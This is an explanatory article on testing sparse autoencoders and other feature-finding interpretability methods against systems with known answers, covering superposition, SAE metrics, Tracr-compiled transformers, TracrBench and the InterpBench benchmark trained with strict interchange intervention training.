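# Testing feature-finding methods in neural networks against known answers and simple baselines

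## What feature-finding methods claim and how the claim can be tested

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate numbers, and interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent. Feature-finding methods address part of this problem by producing a list of candidate concepts, such as French text or program code, from a trained network's intermediate numbers. They also give each concept a location in the network. The best known of these methods is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the first network's intermediate numbers. Nobody knows the correct list of concepts for a real language model, so researchers can't check an SAE's list directly. Instead, they test feature-finding methods on systems whose contents they already know, and compare them with simpler methods on the same task.

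### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this passage is in French". One place to look for a feature is a single entry of the vector, called a neuron. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many others respond to several unrelated things.

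Most feature-finding work therefore assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which need not line up with any neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out this view in detail. If the features have directions w₁, w₂, … and strengths f₁, f₂, …, the activation is the sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … . A strength can be a complicated function of the text; only the step from strengths to activation is linear. Some early evidence came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". It is less clear how far the assumption holds. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) judge that the evidence supports it for some concepts, but that in some networks not every concept is a direction.

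The word "feature" has no agreed definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property that a large enough network would reliably represent with its own neuron. They preferred the third but admitted that it is slightly circular.

A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap a little, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, the features that overlap with it seem slightly active too.

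Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, place three directions of length 1 at 120° to each other, for instance w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The inner product of any two is −0.5. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Its inner products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into 2, 0 and 0, the exact strengths of the three features.

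If feature 2 is also active, with strength 1, the activation becomes (1.5, 0.87), and the same procedure gives 1.5, 0 and 0. Feature 2 is missing from the readout, and feature 1 looks weaker than it is. A better decoder could still recover both strengths if it knew that at most two features were active. But if all three are active with equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0). An input with no features gives the same activation, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

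Superposition works well only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what to generalise from these toy networks to real ones.

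### The sparse autoencoder

Older techniques such as principal component analysis find at most as many directions as there are dimensions, so they cannot list features in superposition. An SAE can, because its hidden layer is much wider than the activation. In the form that *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) takes as its baseline, with simpler letters, the encoder and decoder are

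z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here x is an activation with n entries. E is the encoder matrix, with one row for each of M latents, and M is usually many times n. The vector b holds one offset per latent, and z holds the M latent values. D is the decoder matrix; its column dᵢ is the direction that belongs to latent i, and all the columns together form the dictionary. The vector c is an offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. The output x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make this loss small:

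loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_M|)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second term, the L1 penalty, adds an amount proportional to the value of each active latent, and the experimenter chooses its weight, λ. Training also holds each column of D at length 1. Without that constraint, shrinking the latent values and lengthening the columns to match would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

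Researchers usually describe the result with two numbers, L0 and explained variance. L0 is the average number of latents active at once. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared reconstruction error to the total variance of the activations. A value of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always returning the average activation.

Later designs mostly change how the SAE decides which latents are active:

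- ReLU with an L1 penalty is the original recipe, and it has a known side effect: the penalty shrinks the values of latents that ought to be active.
- TopK has no penalty and keeps only the K largest latent values for each token.
- BatchTopK keeps the K × B largest values across a batch of B tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others; after training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains.
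- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets values below it to zero, and penalises the number of active latents instead of their size.
- Matryoshka SAEs must reconstruct the activation from the first few latents alone, then from a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary, which pushes general concepts into the early latents.

Early papers called the hidden units of an SAE "features". In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) call them "latents" to distinguish what an SAE has learned from what the language model is supposed to represent. They released more than 400 SAEs for Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 language models, with over 30 million latents in total, many of which they expect to overlap. Because experimenters choose how many latents an SAE has, the total is not evidence that the language models represent 30 million features.

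### How latents get their names

A trained SAE does not name the directions it learns. To describe a latent, researchers usually collect the passages on which it has its highest values and ask a language model what they have in common. A language model then uses only that description to predict where the latent will be active on other passages. The accuracy of those predictions is the latent's automated interpretability score.

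Sharkey and colleagues list several reasons to be wary of labels based on top examples. Human annotators gave the same direction in BERT, a language model from 2018, very different meanings depending on which data set the examples came from. Arbitrarily chosen directions also often yield plausible descriptions. Finally, top examples show only what correlates with a latent's activity, which may differ from what causes it.

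### Linear probes and classification scores

To train a linear probe, a researcher chooses a concept, collects texts with and without it, and fits a weight vector v and an offset a so that v·x + a is high for the texts with the concept and low for the others. Unlike an SAE, a probe needs labelled texts, so it finds only concepts that somebody thought to look for. A classifier that takes the values of a few SAE latents as input instead of x is called an SAE probe.

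A successful linear probe shows that the activation carries information about the concept in a form that a linear function can read, but not that the network uses that information. Shi and colleagues point out that even networks with random weights make many properties of their input linearly readable. They also cite a case in which switching off a neuron that detects French text raised the loss by 8% in a language model with 70 million parameters, while switching off such a neuron in a 6.9-billion-parameter model raised it by only 0.2%. A linear probe can also do poorly when the activation does carry the information. If two rare features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, no linear readout explains more than half the variance of either, while the share explained by a ReLU readout approaches 100% as the features become rarer.

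The same scores apply to probes and single latents if we treat a latent as a yes-or-no detector that fires when its value is above zero. For example, in a set of 1,000 texts, a latent labeled "mentions a court case" might fire on 80 of the 100 texts that mention one and on 40 of the 900 that don't.

Precision is the share of firings that are correct, here 80 out of 120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of positive texts on which the latent fires, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.73. It is high only when both precision and recall are high. Accuracy is 94%, which is misleadingly high because a detector that never fired would reach 90%.

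AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses all of a detector's values. The curve plots recall against the share of negative texts wrongly flagged as the threshold for a "yes" moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the chance that a random positive text has a higher value than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the court-case latent had only two values, on and off, its AUROC would be (0.80 + 860/900) ÷ 2, or 0.88. With graded values, it could be anywhere from 0.86 to 0.90, depending on how often the latent's values on the true cases exceed its values on the false alarms.

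The choice of score matters most when a concept is rare. With 9,000 negative texts instead of 900 and the same false-alarm rate, the latent would fire wrongly on 400 of them. Its precision would fall to 0.17 and its F1 to 0.28, while its AUROC would stay at 0.88.

### Why reconstruction and labels are not enough

Neither a low reconstruction error nor sensible labels show that an SAE's latents are features the network uses. Shi and colleagues separate six claims that people often confuse. The weakest is that the activation carries some information about a property. The next two are that a given kind of decoder can read the property accurately and that a method has found the property's actual direction. Two stronger claims concern the network's behaviour. One is that the network works as before when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and the other is that changing the feature changes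 the output by the route the researcher proposes. The strongest claim is that an explanation in terms of features predicts what the network will do in cases that weren't used to build the explanation. Evidence for one of these claims does not automatically support another.

Reconstruction error tests little of this, because it weights a direction by how much activations vary along it and not by its effect on the output. Shi and colleagues report a case in which an SAE had 593 latents close to a single high-variance direction, yet disturbing that direction anywhere after the first token barely changed the text the network produced. Optimizing for sparsity can also give misleading latents. When a word is "elephant", using one latent to represent both the word and the fact that it begins with "e" incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using two. The SAE may therefore learn a latent for words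 beginning with "e" except "elephant", which would be an odd concept for a network to have.

The remaining error can also matter more than it seems. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which replacing GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents raised its loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) gives reason to doubt both kinds of evidence. On artificial data, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7–9% of the true features. On real activations, SAEs with partly random components scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When Lieberum and colleagues released their SAEs in 2024, they wrote that the field had no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

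### Systems with a known answer

One remedy is to test the method where the correct answer is known. An experimenter can write a program and compile it into a network's weights, or train a network to follow a chosen circuit (the subset of components that carries out a task). A network trained on board games also has exact labels, because the rules determine the state of the board at every move. Researchers can also generate artificial activations from a list of planted directions, without using a network. They can then check whether an SAE's directions match the planted ones and whether its latents fire when the planted features are active.

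Failure on such a system is usually more informative than success. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, call their artificial data a "lower-bound test". The data are sums of sparse features along fixed directions, which is what SAEs assume, so an SAE design that fails on them is very unlikely to work on a real language model. A pass shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold, and they may not hold in a real network. Real features may be curved. Some language models, for example, appear to represent the days of the week as a circle in two dimensions. Features may also build up over several layers, while an ordinary SAE takes input from only one. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a field that concentrates on toy models risks developing methods that do not generalise to the systems people care about.

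A failed test also needs careful interpretation. The experimenter decides how often the features fire and how much they overlap, and Shi and colleagues note that SAE recovery rates depend heavily on such choices. When the known answer is only a partial list, as with the squares of a chessboard, a latent that matches nothing on the list may still track something real that the researchers left out.

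### Comparison with a simple baseline

The other remedy is to test whether a simpler method does as well on real language models. Sharkey and colleagues consider the most demanding test of an interpretability tool to be a fair comparison with strong alternatives, on real tasks not chosen to make the tool look good. They argue that without such comparisons, a field drifts towards methods that work only on easy cases.

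The baseline determines what a comparison can show. Random directions and untrained networks are controls. If an SAE with random directions scores nearly as well as a trained one, the score is poor evidence that training found anything, though the trained directions could still be good ones that the score fails to distinguish from random ones. Linear probes and prompting (asking the language model in words) are practical alternatives, and comparing an SAE with them helps show whether it is worth the computing power it requires. That amount can be large. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of the computing power that went into training GPT-3. In the largest comparisons so far, probes have outperformed SAEs at classifying texts, and prompting has outperformed them at steering what a model writes.

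Losing to a probe limits the case for using SAEs on those tasks, but it does not prove that the latents are false. The probe learns from labelled examples of the tested concept, while the SAE has to describe everything in the activation without knowing which concept will be tested. Beating the probe would not prove that the latents are correct either, since a latent can be a useful detector of a concept without being the unit the network computes with.

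Sharkey and colleagues offer several explanations for why an SAE may lack a good latent for a concept a researcher is looking for. The network may divide up the subject differently than the researcher does, the dictionary may be too small, or the training text may contain too little of the concept. They cite SAEs trained on general text that lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them. Researchers can't tell from a low score on a real model which of these explanations applies, which is one reason Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give for building data in which the true features are known.

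## Tracr: transformers compiled from a written program

Tracr is a compiler from Google DeepMind that builds transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A user writes a short program, and Tracr converts it into the weights of a working transformer without any training. Because the weights come from the program, the user knows every variable in the network, the direction that stores it and the layer that computes it, and can check a feature-finding method's results against that list.

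### A programming language shaped like a transformer

A transformer alternates between attention layers and feed-forward layers, also called MLPs. An attention layer moves information between tokens using attention heads, each of which computes a weighted average over the input tokens. An MLP transforms each token's activation separately. Each layer adds its output to the activations it receives, so later layers can use the outputs of earlier ones.

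Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a programming language called RASP around these two kinds of layer. A RASP variable is a sequence with one value per token. Two variables come built in: `tokens` holds the input, and `indices` holds the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. A program builds new variables from these with a few operations:

- Elementwise operations compute each value from values at the same position, as a feed-forward layer does. For the input "hello", `indices` is [0, 1, 2, 3, 4] and `3 * indices` is [0, 3, 6, 9, 12].
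- `select` compares every position with every other and produces a table of yes-or-no answers, which corresponds to a pattern of attention.
- `aggregate` averages a variable over the positions that `select` has marked. The two operations together correspond to an attention head.
- `selector_width` counts how many positions `select` has marked for each token.

RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues used RASP programs to predict how many layers and heads a transformer needs for a task. They did not convert the programs into weights, which Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) later did in *Tracr*.

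### Compiling a three-line program

Their main example computes, at each token, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr first turns the program into a graph of which variables depend on which. Here `is_x` depends on `tokens`, and `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x` and `indices`. It then lists the values each variable can take. The lists are finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length. With at most four tokens, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 1.

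In the third step, Tracr translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-built network parts. The first line of the program becomes a small feed-forward block that outputs 1 if the token is "x" and 0 otherwise. The other two lines become one attention head.

The fourth step assigns these parts to layers so that each part comes after everything it depends on. The feed-forward block goes into the first feed-forward layer and the head into the second attention layer. The architecture always starts with an attention layer and ends with a feed-forward layer, so the model also has a first attention layer and a last feed-forward layer that do nothing.

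Tracr then reserves a separate part of the activation space for each variable throughout the network, with every part at right angles to the others. A categorical variable such as `tokens` gets one direction for each possible value, with a 1 in the direction of the current value and 0 in the rest. A numerical variable gets a single direction. The example needs 14 directions: 12 for the input (the token, its position and a constant 1), one for `is_x` and one for `frac_prevs`. In the sixth and last step, Tracr writes out the weight matrices.

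For the input "x a c x", the activations at the end of the network are as follows, excluding directions with a value of 0 at all four tokens.

| Direction | x | a | c | x | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens:x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | input |
| `tokens:a` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | input |
| `tokens:c` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | input |
| `indices:0` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | input |
| `indices:1` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | input |
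| `indices:2` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | input |
| `indices:3` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | input |
| `one` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | input |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | first feed-forward layer |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | second attention layer |

The value at "c" is 1/3 because the head averages `is_x` over the three tokens up to and including "c", which gives (1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3. The head gives the first "x", "a" and "c" a score of 1 each and the last "x" a score of 0. A marker that Tracr places before every input gets 1/2. The head multiplies these scores by 100 and applies the softmax function, which makes each weight proportional to the exponential of its scaled score. The three selected tokens therefore get a weight of almost exactly 1/3 each, and the last "x" and the marker get almost none. Tracr includes the marker for programs in which a token selects nothing. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so the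 marker then takes all the weight.

This answer key is complete, but it should be used with some care. From the first feed-forward layer onwards, `is_x` and `tokens:x` are always equal. An SAE with an L1 penalty could represent them with two latents, each with value 1, for a penalty of 2λ. It could also use one latent that points halfway between the two directions, with value √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the penalty favours the merged latent, which a strict comparison with the program would count as an error.

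Lindner and colleagues suggest using compiled models to check what linear probes reveal about where a network represents a feature. A probe for "this token is x" would succeed on the input, before the network has computed `is_x`, because `tokens:x` already carries the same information.

### Squeezing the model into fewer dimensions

The compiled model has as many dimensions as directions, so it has no superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to create superposition by compressing the model. They added a matrix that maps the 14 dimensions to a smaller number whenever a layer writes to the activation, and maps them back whenever a layer reads from it. They trained only this matrix, with a loss that gave equal weight to the error in the final output and the difference between each layer's output and its output in the original model.

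The model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14, but got worse below 6. Lindner and colleagues examined an 8-dimensional version to see which directions remained. `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, which the calculation depends on, mostly had their own dimensions. The directions for "a", "b" and "c" disappeared, since the program only checks whether a token is "x". The position directions, only one of which is active at a time, remained but overlapped, much like the sparse features in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues.

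For comparison, Lindner and colleagues reduced the model to 8 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which activations vary most, whether or not the task needs them. It did not separate the useful variables from the useless ones in the same way.

In the compressed model, `is_x` and `tokens:x` came to share part of the space, apparently because they carry nearly the same information. The toy networks could not show this because their features were unrelated. A feature-finder that returned a single direction for both would describe the compressed network fairly well, even though the program lists two variables.

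The problem was more serious with a second program, which sorts a list of distinct numbers by counting how many others are smaller than each number and moving the number to that position. After compression, the model still sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 would mean that they pointed the same way. The compiled model used a separate direction for each possible target position, while the compressed model seemed to store the position as a single number along one direction. Lindner and colleagues concluded that the program's labels are no longer an exact ground truth after compression. This is a problem for testing SAEs, because the compression that introduces superposition also makes the labels unreliable.

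Compression may not even produce much superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many features a layer holds from how activity is spread over an SAE's latents. If latent i accounts for a share pᵢ of the total activity, the effective number of features is the exponential of −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Five equally active features give 5, or 2.5 features per neuron in a layer with two neurons. Any ratio above 1 indicates superposition.

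On toy models with known features, the estimate correlated with the reference measure at 0.94. When Bereska and colleagues compressed networks trained on algorithmic tasks, the ratio did not rise above 1. They think this is probably because the inputs to such tasks are not sparse. The estimate depends on the SAE, so an SAE that failed to separate overlapping features could also produce a low ratio.

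### Feature-finders on compiled models

Researchers have used compiled models more often to test circuit-finding methods than feature-finding methods. Soon after an early version of Tracr appeared, Conmy and colleagues used it to evaluate ACDC, an algorithm that disrupts a network's connections one at a time and discards those that barely affect the output.

Tests of SAEs on compiled models seem to be rare, but O'Neill and Bui (2024) ran one in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*. Their method trains an SAE on the outputs of attention heads, using examples in which the network performs a task and examples in which it can't. For each head and example, they record which latent has the highest value. A head probably belongs to the circuit if many of its latents have the highest value only when the network performs the task.

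They compiled four programs: reversing a list, computing the fraction of earlier tokens equal to a given one, sorting, and sorting by frequency. The method perfectly separated the circuit's parts from the rest in all four, with an AUROC of 1.0. On three tasks in ordinarily trained language models, its best scores for finding heads were between 0.82 and 0.95.

The perfect score is weak evidence because of how O'Neill and Bui made the negative examples. A compiled model does only one task, so no input switches its circuit off, and they had to alter the activations directly. They set attention vectors to zero where the corresponding compiled weights were non-zero, and added random noise where the weights were all zero. The known answer therefore determined how the negative examples differed from the positive ones, and O'Neill and Bui call the task relatively simple for this reason. The test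 also checked only which parts of the attention heads were in use, not whether any latent matched a variable such as `is_x`.

RASP is unfamiliar and slow to write, and the resulting shortage of programs has also held back this kind of testing. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, released 121 programs with their compiled transformers. Most programs contain between 3 and 10 RASP functions, the longest contains 43, and the largest transformer has 2.7 million parameters. Thurnherr and Scheurer had hoped that language models could write the programs. GPT-4 Turbo solved 57 of 101 test tasks in RASP when given 20 examples and five attempts per task, and 96% of the same tasks in Python. Its RASP solutions were mostly short programs, and the researchers wrote many of the others by hand. They expected this limitation to fade as language models improved.

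Random generation can supply far more programs. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) uses Tracr to produce a large set of programs paired with weights, then trains a second network on them to translate weights back into RASP. Thurnherr and Scheurer object that programs built by randomly recombining basic operations are often hard to understand and do not correspond to realistic algorithms. Such programs are useful for training a decompiler, but researchers need programs with meaningful variables to judge the output of a feature-finding method.

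Friedman and colleagues (2023) worked in the opposite direction. They constrained a transformer during training so that they could convert it into a readable program, as *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains. The weights are therefore learned, but the constraints limit which networks training can produce.

### How far compiled weights resemble trained ones

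The main objection to all of these tests is that compiled networks are very unlike trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero. None of its features are in superposition, either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes the attention in compiled networks as exclusively "hard", meaning that a head either selects a token or ignores it, whereas trained heads can spread their weight unevenly over many tokens.

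Because of these differences, a method can pass a test without any real ability to find features. In the table above, every feature lies exactly along one entry of the activation. A method that returned the 14 entries as its list of features would get every direction right, but it would be useless on a language model. Lindner and colleagues recognised this and suggested rotating the activation space to hide the features. Rotation would defeat that shortcut, but the features would still be at right angles to each other and would not outnumber the dimensions.

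A method can also fail on a compiled model for reasons that would not matter on other models. SAEs, for example, rely on features that appear in many combinations. The example program has a vocabulary of four letters, so there are only 256 possible inputs of length four, and each token always has exactly one active letter direction and one active position direction. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that a method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, which would make failure on a compiled model decisive. Lindner and colleagues allow that some methods may depend on properties that only trained networks have. Their view seems right for SAEs, because an uncompressed compiled model has no superposition to undo.

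Some evidence suggests that the mismatch affects results. On 11 tasks, Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on several versions of the same network, including one that was compiled, one trained ordinarily, and one trained to keep a known circuit. They replaced the components ACDC rejected with their average activations and measured the remaining accuracy. The results for the version trained to keep a known circuit followed those for the ordinarily trained version more closely than the compiled version's results did.

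Even if the compiled weights are unrealistic, trained transformers could still learn the same algorithms, but the evidence for this is mixed. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on eight tasks, using the sizes that their programs predicted. The best ones reached between 96% and 100% accuracy, but their attention patterns fully matched the program's on only one task, counting how often each token occurs. In sorting, transformers with one layer fewer than the program requires still averaged 99% accuracy, apparently by counting each token and working out the sorted order from the counts, which is possible when the vocabulary is small. On three of the harder tasks, Weiss and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the program's attention patterns, and the transformers then learned similar patterns and reached over 99% accuracy. A transformer can therefore carry out the written solution,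 but ordinary training often leads to a different one.

More recent work is more favourable to RASP. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, rewrite a trained transformer as a RASP program, then use interventions to find a small part of the program that is enough for the task. When small transformers worked on inputs longer than those in training, the method often recovered simple programs from them. This suggests that some trained networks compute in steps like the ones Tracr compiles, at least on algorithmic and formal-language tasks. It does not make Tracr's compiled activations any more realistic, which matters for testing SAEs because they work from activations.

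Compiled models also have limits that better weights would not remove. RASP programs return definite answers, while language models return probabilities for the next token, and components of their circuits often make particular tokens more or less likely. Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model. They recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method.

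One response is to keep the written program but train the weights, penalizing the network whenever it departs from the program's circuit. Gupta and colleagues built their benchmark this way but left SAEs out of their evaluation because each network performs only one task and has too few features. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) trained networks in which several known circuits share one feed-forward layer, and proposed testing SAEs on them as future work.

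## InterpBench: trained transformers with a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench, a benchmark of 86 small transformers, each trained to implement a known circuit. They chose in advance which attention heads and feed-forward layers should perform the computation in each model.

The alternative is to test methods on circuits that people have worked out by hand in real language models, but those circuits may be wrong. A much-used example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI). The task is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Gupta and colleagues replaced the activations of one component at a time with activations from another sentence. This changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average for components in the circuit and 0.9% for components outside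 it, and some components outside had larger effects than some inside. The first feed-forward layer, which Wang and colleagues did not study, changed the answer almost every time. If a method finds a different circuit from this one, it is hard to know which is wrong.

### Interchange interventions

InterpBench's training method builds on a test called an interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and saves the value of one internal component. They run the network again on another input, the base, but overwrite that component with the saved value. They do the same with the algorithm the network is supposed to follow, overwriting the variable that corresponds to the component. If the component plays that variable's role, the network and the algorithm should give the same output after the swap.

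Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give a small example. A network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and has to report whether both are true. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1

A positive output means "true". The network is right on all four possible inputs, giving 0.05 for (1, 1) and negative numbers for the other three. The proposed explanation is that h₁ stores whether the first input is true, h₂ stores whether the second is true, and the output combines them.

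With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, we swap the first variable. The algorithm now has "true" for both inputs, the first from the source and the second from the base, so it outputs "true". In the network, h₁ is now 0.45, from the source, and h₂ is still 0.5, from the base. The output is 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, which means "false". The explanation fails on this swap even though the network never makes a mistake on an ordinary input. Ordinary testing could not have revealed the problem, because no input produces this pair of hidden values.

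There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, which makes 32 interventions. The network agrees with the algorithm on 26 of them, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%. If the two agree on every intervention, Geiger and colleagues call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. For larger networks, researchers usually have to estimate the accuracy from a random sample of pairs.

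### From a test to a training method

Interchange intervention training (IIT) uses the same comparison as a loss. At each step, the experimenter makes the same swap in a variable of the algorithm and the matching component of the network, then adjusts the weights to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's. In the example above, a single update raised the weight connecting x₁ to h₁ from 0.45 to about 0.50 and the weight connecting x₂ to h₂ from 0.5 to about 0.55, and made small changes to the output layer. After this update, the swap that had failed gives about 0.13, which means "true", and the network agrees with the algorithm on all 32 interventions.

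Geiger and colleagues used IIT to build useful structure into networks, and it gave the best results in their experiments on images, navigation commands and sentence pairs. A benchmark with a known circuit must also ensure that components with no counterpart in the algorithm take no part in the computation. IIT doesn't ensure this, because it never intervenes on those components.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that should compute 3x + 2 and has three internal nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Such a network could go wrong if the circuit node holds 3x + 2, the other two hold x and −x, and the output is the sum of all three. The extra nodes cancel on every ordinary input, so the output is always correct. Swapping the circuit node also gives the expected result, so the network passes every test in IIT. But if the base is 1 and the source is 5, swapping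 only the node that holds x gives 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, when the correct output is 5. A circuit-finding method that included this node would describe the network correctly, but including it would count as an error under the answer key.

Their stricter version, Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT), combines three losses:

- The IIT loss compares the network's output after swapping a circuit component with the algorithm's output after swapping the matching variable. It prevents a circuit component from playing a different role from the one the experimenter assigned to it.
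- The strictness loss swaps a component outside the circuit and compares the network's output with the correct answer for the base input. It prevents components outside the circuit from doing part of the work.
- The behaviour loss compares the network's output with the correct answer when nothing is swapped. It prevents the network from fitting the interventions at the expense of ordinary inputs.

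In the original procedure, the strictness loss swaps only one outside component at a time. This allows backup behaviour, in which one component takes over when another is disrupted, so no single swap changes the answer. For models they added later, Gupta and colleagues instead chose each outside component with 50% probability and swapped all the chosen ones together.

The strictness loss also doesn't penalize a component outside the circuit for adding the same amount to the activation on every input, because swapping its output on one input for its output on another changes nothing.

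### The models and their programs

Gupta and colleagues report that 85 of the 86 circuits come from RASP programs compiled with Tracr. They obtained 26 programs by prompting GPT-4 and took 59 from TracrBench. The remaining model performs the IOI task with a simplified version of the circuit from GPT-2, in which one head finds the repeated name, a second passes the information on, and a third raises the score of every name except the repeated one. Their published evaluation covers the IOI model and 16 of the compiled programs. The tasks include computing the fraction of tokens so far that are "x" (the main example in the Tracr paper), removing consecutive duplicates, and flagging spam by its keywords.

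Gupta and colleagues trained each new transformer to match a compiled one, which serves as the algorithm. The new transformer has up to four attention heads per layer and the compiled one usually has one or two, so some of the new heads can lie outside the circuit. Each compiled head corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new transformer, and each compiled feed-forward layer corresponds to the one at the same depth. They trained the 16 main models until each one passed every interchange and strictness test on held-out data, which usually took one to eight hours on one graphics card.

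The circuits in InterpBench are less varied than the number of models suggests. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) excluded 48 models because, with each attention head treated as a unit, their circuits were the same as those of eight others. Much of this repetition probably arises because many TracrBench programs apply one function to each number separately, such as doubling it, cubing it or checking whether it is prime. Tan and colleagues also found one defective model. When they applied SIIT to 30 more TracrBench programs, 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on held-out inputs. SIIT evidently needs tuning for each task, and Gupta and colleagues had also found that its results varied widely between random seeds on some tasks.

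### Checking that the network uses the circuit

Gupta and colleagues swapped each component separately and measured how often the output changed. In networks trained with IIT alone, many components outside the circuit had large effects. In the SIIT networks, swapping most components in the circuit changed the output every time, while swapping those outside it almost never did. The largest effect of any outside component in the main models was 9%.

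They had used this kind of intervention in training, so they repeated the measurement with two others. Replacing a component's activation with its average over the data set gave a similar separation, but replacing it with zeros did not. In the model that subtracts the fraction of closing brackets so far from the fraction of opening ones, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed the output 75% of the time. This may be partly because zeroing a component also removes any constant it contributes. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the result may mean the circuits "are not entirely true", though they add that researchers generally consider zeroing an unreliable intervention.

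A harder test is to replace all the outside components with their averages at once. Accuracy then ranged from 63% to 100% on the 14 classification tasks, and was 53% and 0% on the two tasks with numerical answers. The 0% depends on how close an answer must be to count as correct. None of the answers for the fraction of "x" tokens were within 0.05 of the original, but 84% were within 0.25, which is still a wide margin for a number between 0 and 1. Replacing many components together can also put a network into states that never occur in normal use, so a drop in accuracy does not prove that the outside components were computing anything. Still, these results mean that the answer key is more reliable for single components than for the circuit as a whole.

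### Comparing the weights with ordinary ones

Gupta and colleagues checked realism by comparing the weights of one feed-forward layer across several networks for the same task. They used KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence from an ordinarily trained network was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the SIIT network.

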